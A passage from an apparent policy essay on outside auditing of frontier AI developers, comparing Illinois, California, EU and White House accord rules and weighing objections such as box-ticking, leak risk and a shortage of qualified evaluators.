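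Protecting staff makes it more likely that someone outside the company learns of an omission. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says that from 2028 large developers in Illinois must set up anonymous internal reporting channels and may not retaliate against people who use them. Such channels are much less useful when managers are hiding a problem than when they don't know about it.

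For that case, staff need a protected way to speak to a regulator or an evaluator. A law specifying what employees may tell an evaluator could also reduce the kind of uncertainty that followed OpenAI's dismissals. Anonymity alone gives limited protection, because if only five people knew about a leaked test result, each is an obvious suspect.

### What current rules require

Few current rules make developers show evidence to an outside evaluator, and the strictest have not yet taken effect.

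| Rule | Binding or voluntary | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Binding | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents, but no outside audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Binding, mostly from January 2028 | A yearly outside audit, with the full report going to the state and a redacted summary to the public |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Registration binding for auditors; audits voluntary for developers | A public register of auditors and a state-approved tier of them |
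| EU AI Act | Binding | Risk assessments and incident reports for regulators |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary to sign | A safety report for the EU's AI Office and, in many cases, outside evaluation |
| White House accord (2026) | Voluntary | An external auditor, which reports to the company's board |

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing serious risks, and it protects whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. Both laws, like the one in Illinois, cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains. The laws apply to any developer whose models are available in the state, wherever it is based. These laws make developers put their promises in writing, so outsiders can at least compare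 those promises with what the developers later do.

Illinois was the first state to require an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying only on documents developers write about themselves. The audit checks whether a developer complies with its own framework, so a developer with a modest framework has less to prove.

California's newer laws regulate auditors instead of requiring audits. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors may not review their own earlier work or have financial interests likely to impair their objectivity, and must keep their records for at least ten years. They also can't assign an audit to anyone who was responsible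 for its subject at the developer within the past year. A voluntary audit may reduce a developer's legal liability. Nine days after signing the laws, the governor ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside AI companies.

The EU combines a binding law with a voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so it covers more models. A developer can show that it complies by signing the code, or it can propose another way to comply. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories must send the AI Office a report on each covered model. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone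 qualified.

The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on the scope of the audit.

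CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates for these commitments that the White House announced in early December. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and they aim to have held the board committee's first meeting. The public will soon be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to see what the auditor can examine or whether the company acts on the findings.

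### The case against compulsion

Compulsory disclosure may discourage testing, so a law would also need to require certain tests or let an evaluator run them.

Another objection is that audits turn into paperwork, as they did under Gujarat's old system, when the regulator barely read the reports. But in the experiment, auditors doing the same kind of audit reported far more honestly, which suggests that the problem was their incentives more than the fact that audits were mandatory.

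AI audits could also become box-ticking because nobody yet knows exactly what a good one should contain. The Canadian guidance warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming or limit innovation. To avoid locking in specific tests for years, a law can set general duties, such as giving an auditor access to records, and let a public body update the technical standards. The law could also require the auditor to give its own opinion of the risk, as METR does in its reviews, as well as a verdict on whether the developer followed its framework.

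Compulsory audits also increase the risk of leaks, and some rules that make auditors more independent, such as requiring developers to change evaluators regularly, increase it further. If each evaluator has a 3% chance of leaking a developer's secrets, the risk over six years is 3% with a single evaluator, about 6% with a new one every three years, and 17% with a new one every year. Developers can also let evaluators inspect the most sensitive records on the company's premises, and different audiences can receive different amounts of detail, as in Illinois. None of these measures removes the risk, so lawmakers have to judge whether a particular secret is worth sharing.

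The shortage of qualified evaluators may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. The six signatories of the White House accord need external auditors within the same few weeks, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If demand grows faster than expertise, developers may end up with auditors that can check documents but can't tell whether a test was any good. Registration in California won't prevent this by itself, because auditors mainly have to describe their services, certifications and procedures, though the state's voluntary tier does require evidence of expertise.

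A shortage of auditors can also result from how the market works. Many of Gujarat's most respected auditors told the researchers that they had scaled back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't profit from accurate reports. Steady work at a fair price might draw more skilled people into AI evaluation, which is a reason to announce compulsory audits well before they begin.

Until then, a rule may need an exception, like the one in the EU code, for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. The exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release, but it gives developers a reason not to look very hard. A regulator could limit this by keeping its own list of qualified evaluators and granting the exception only when none is available.
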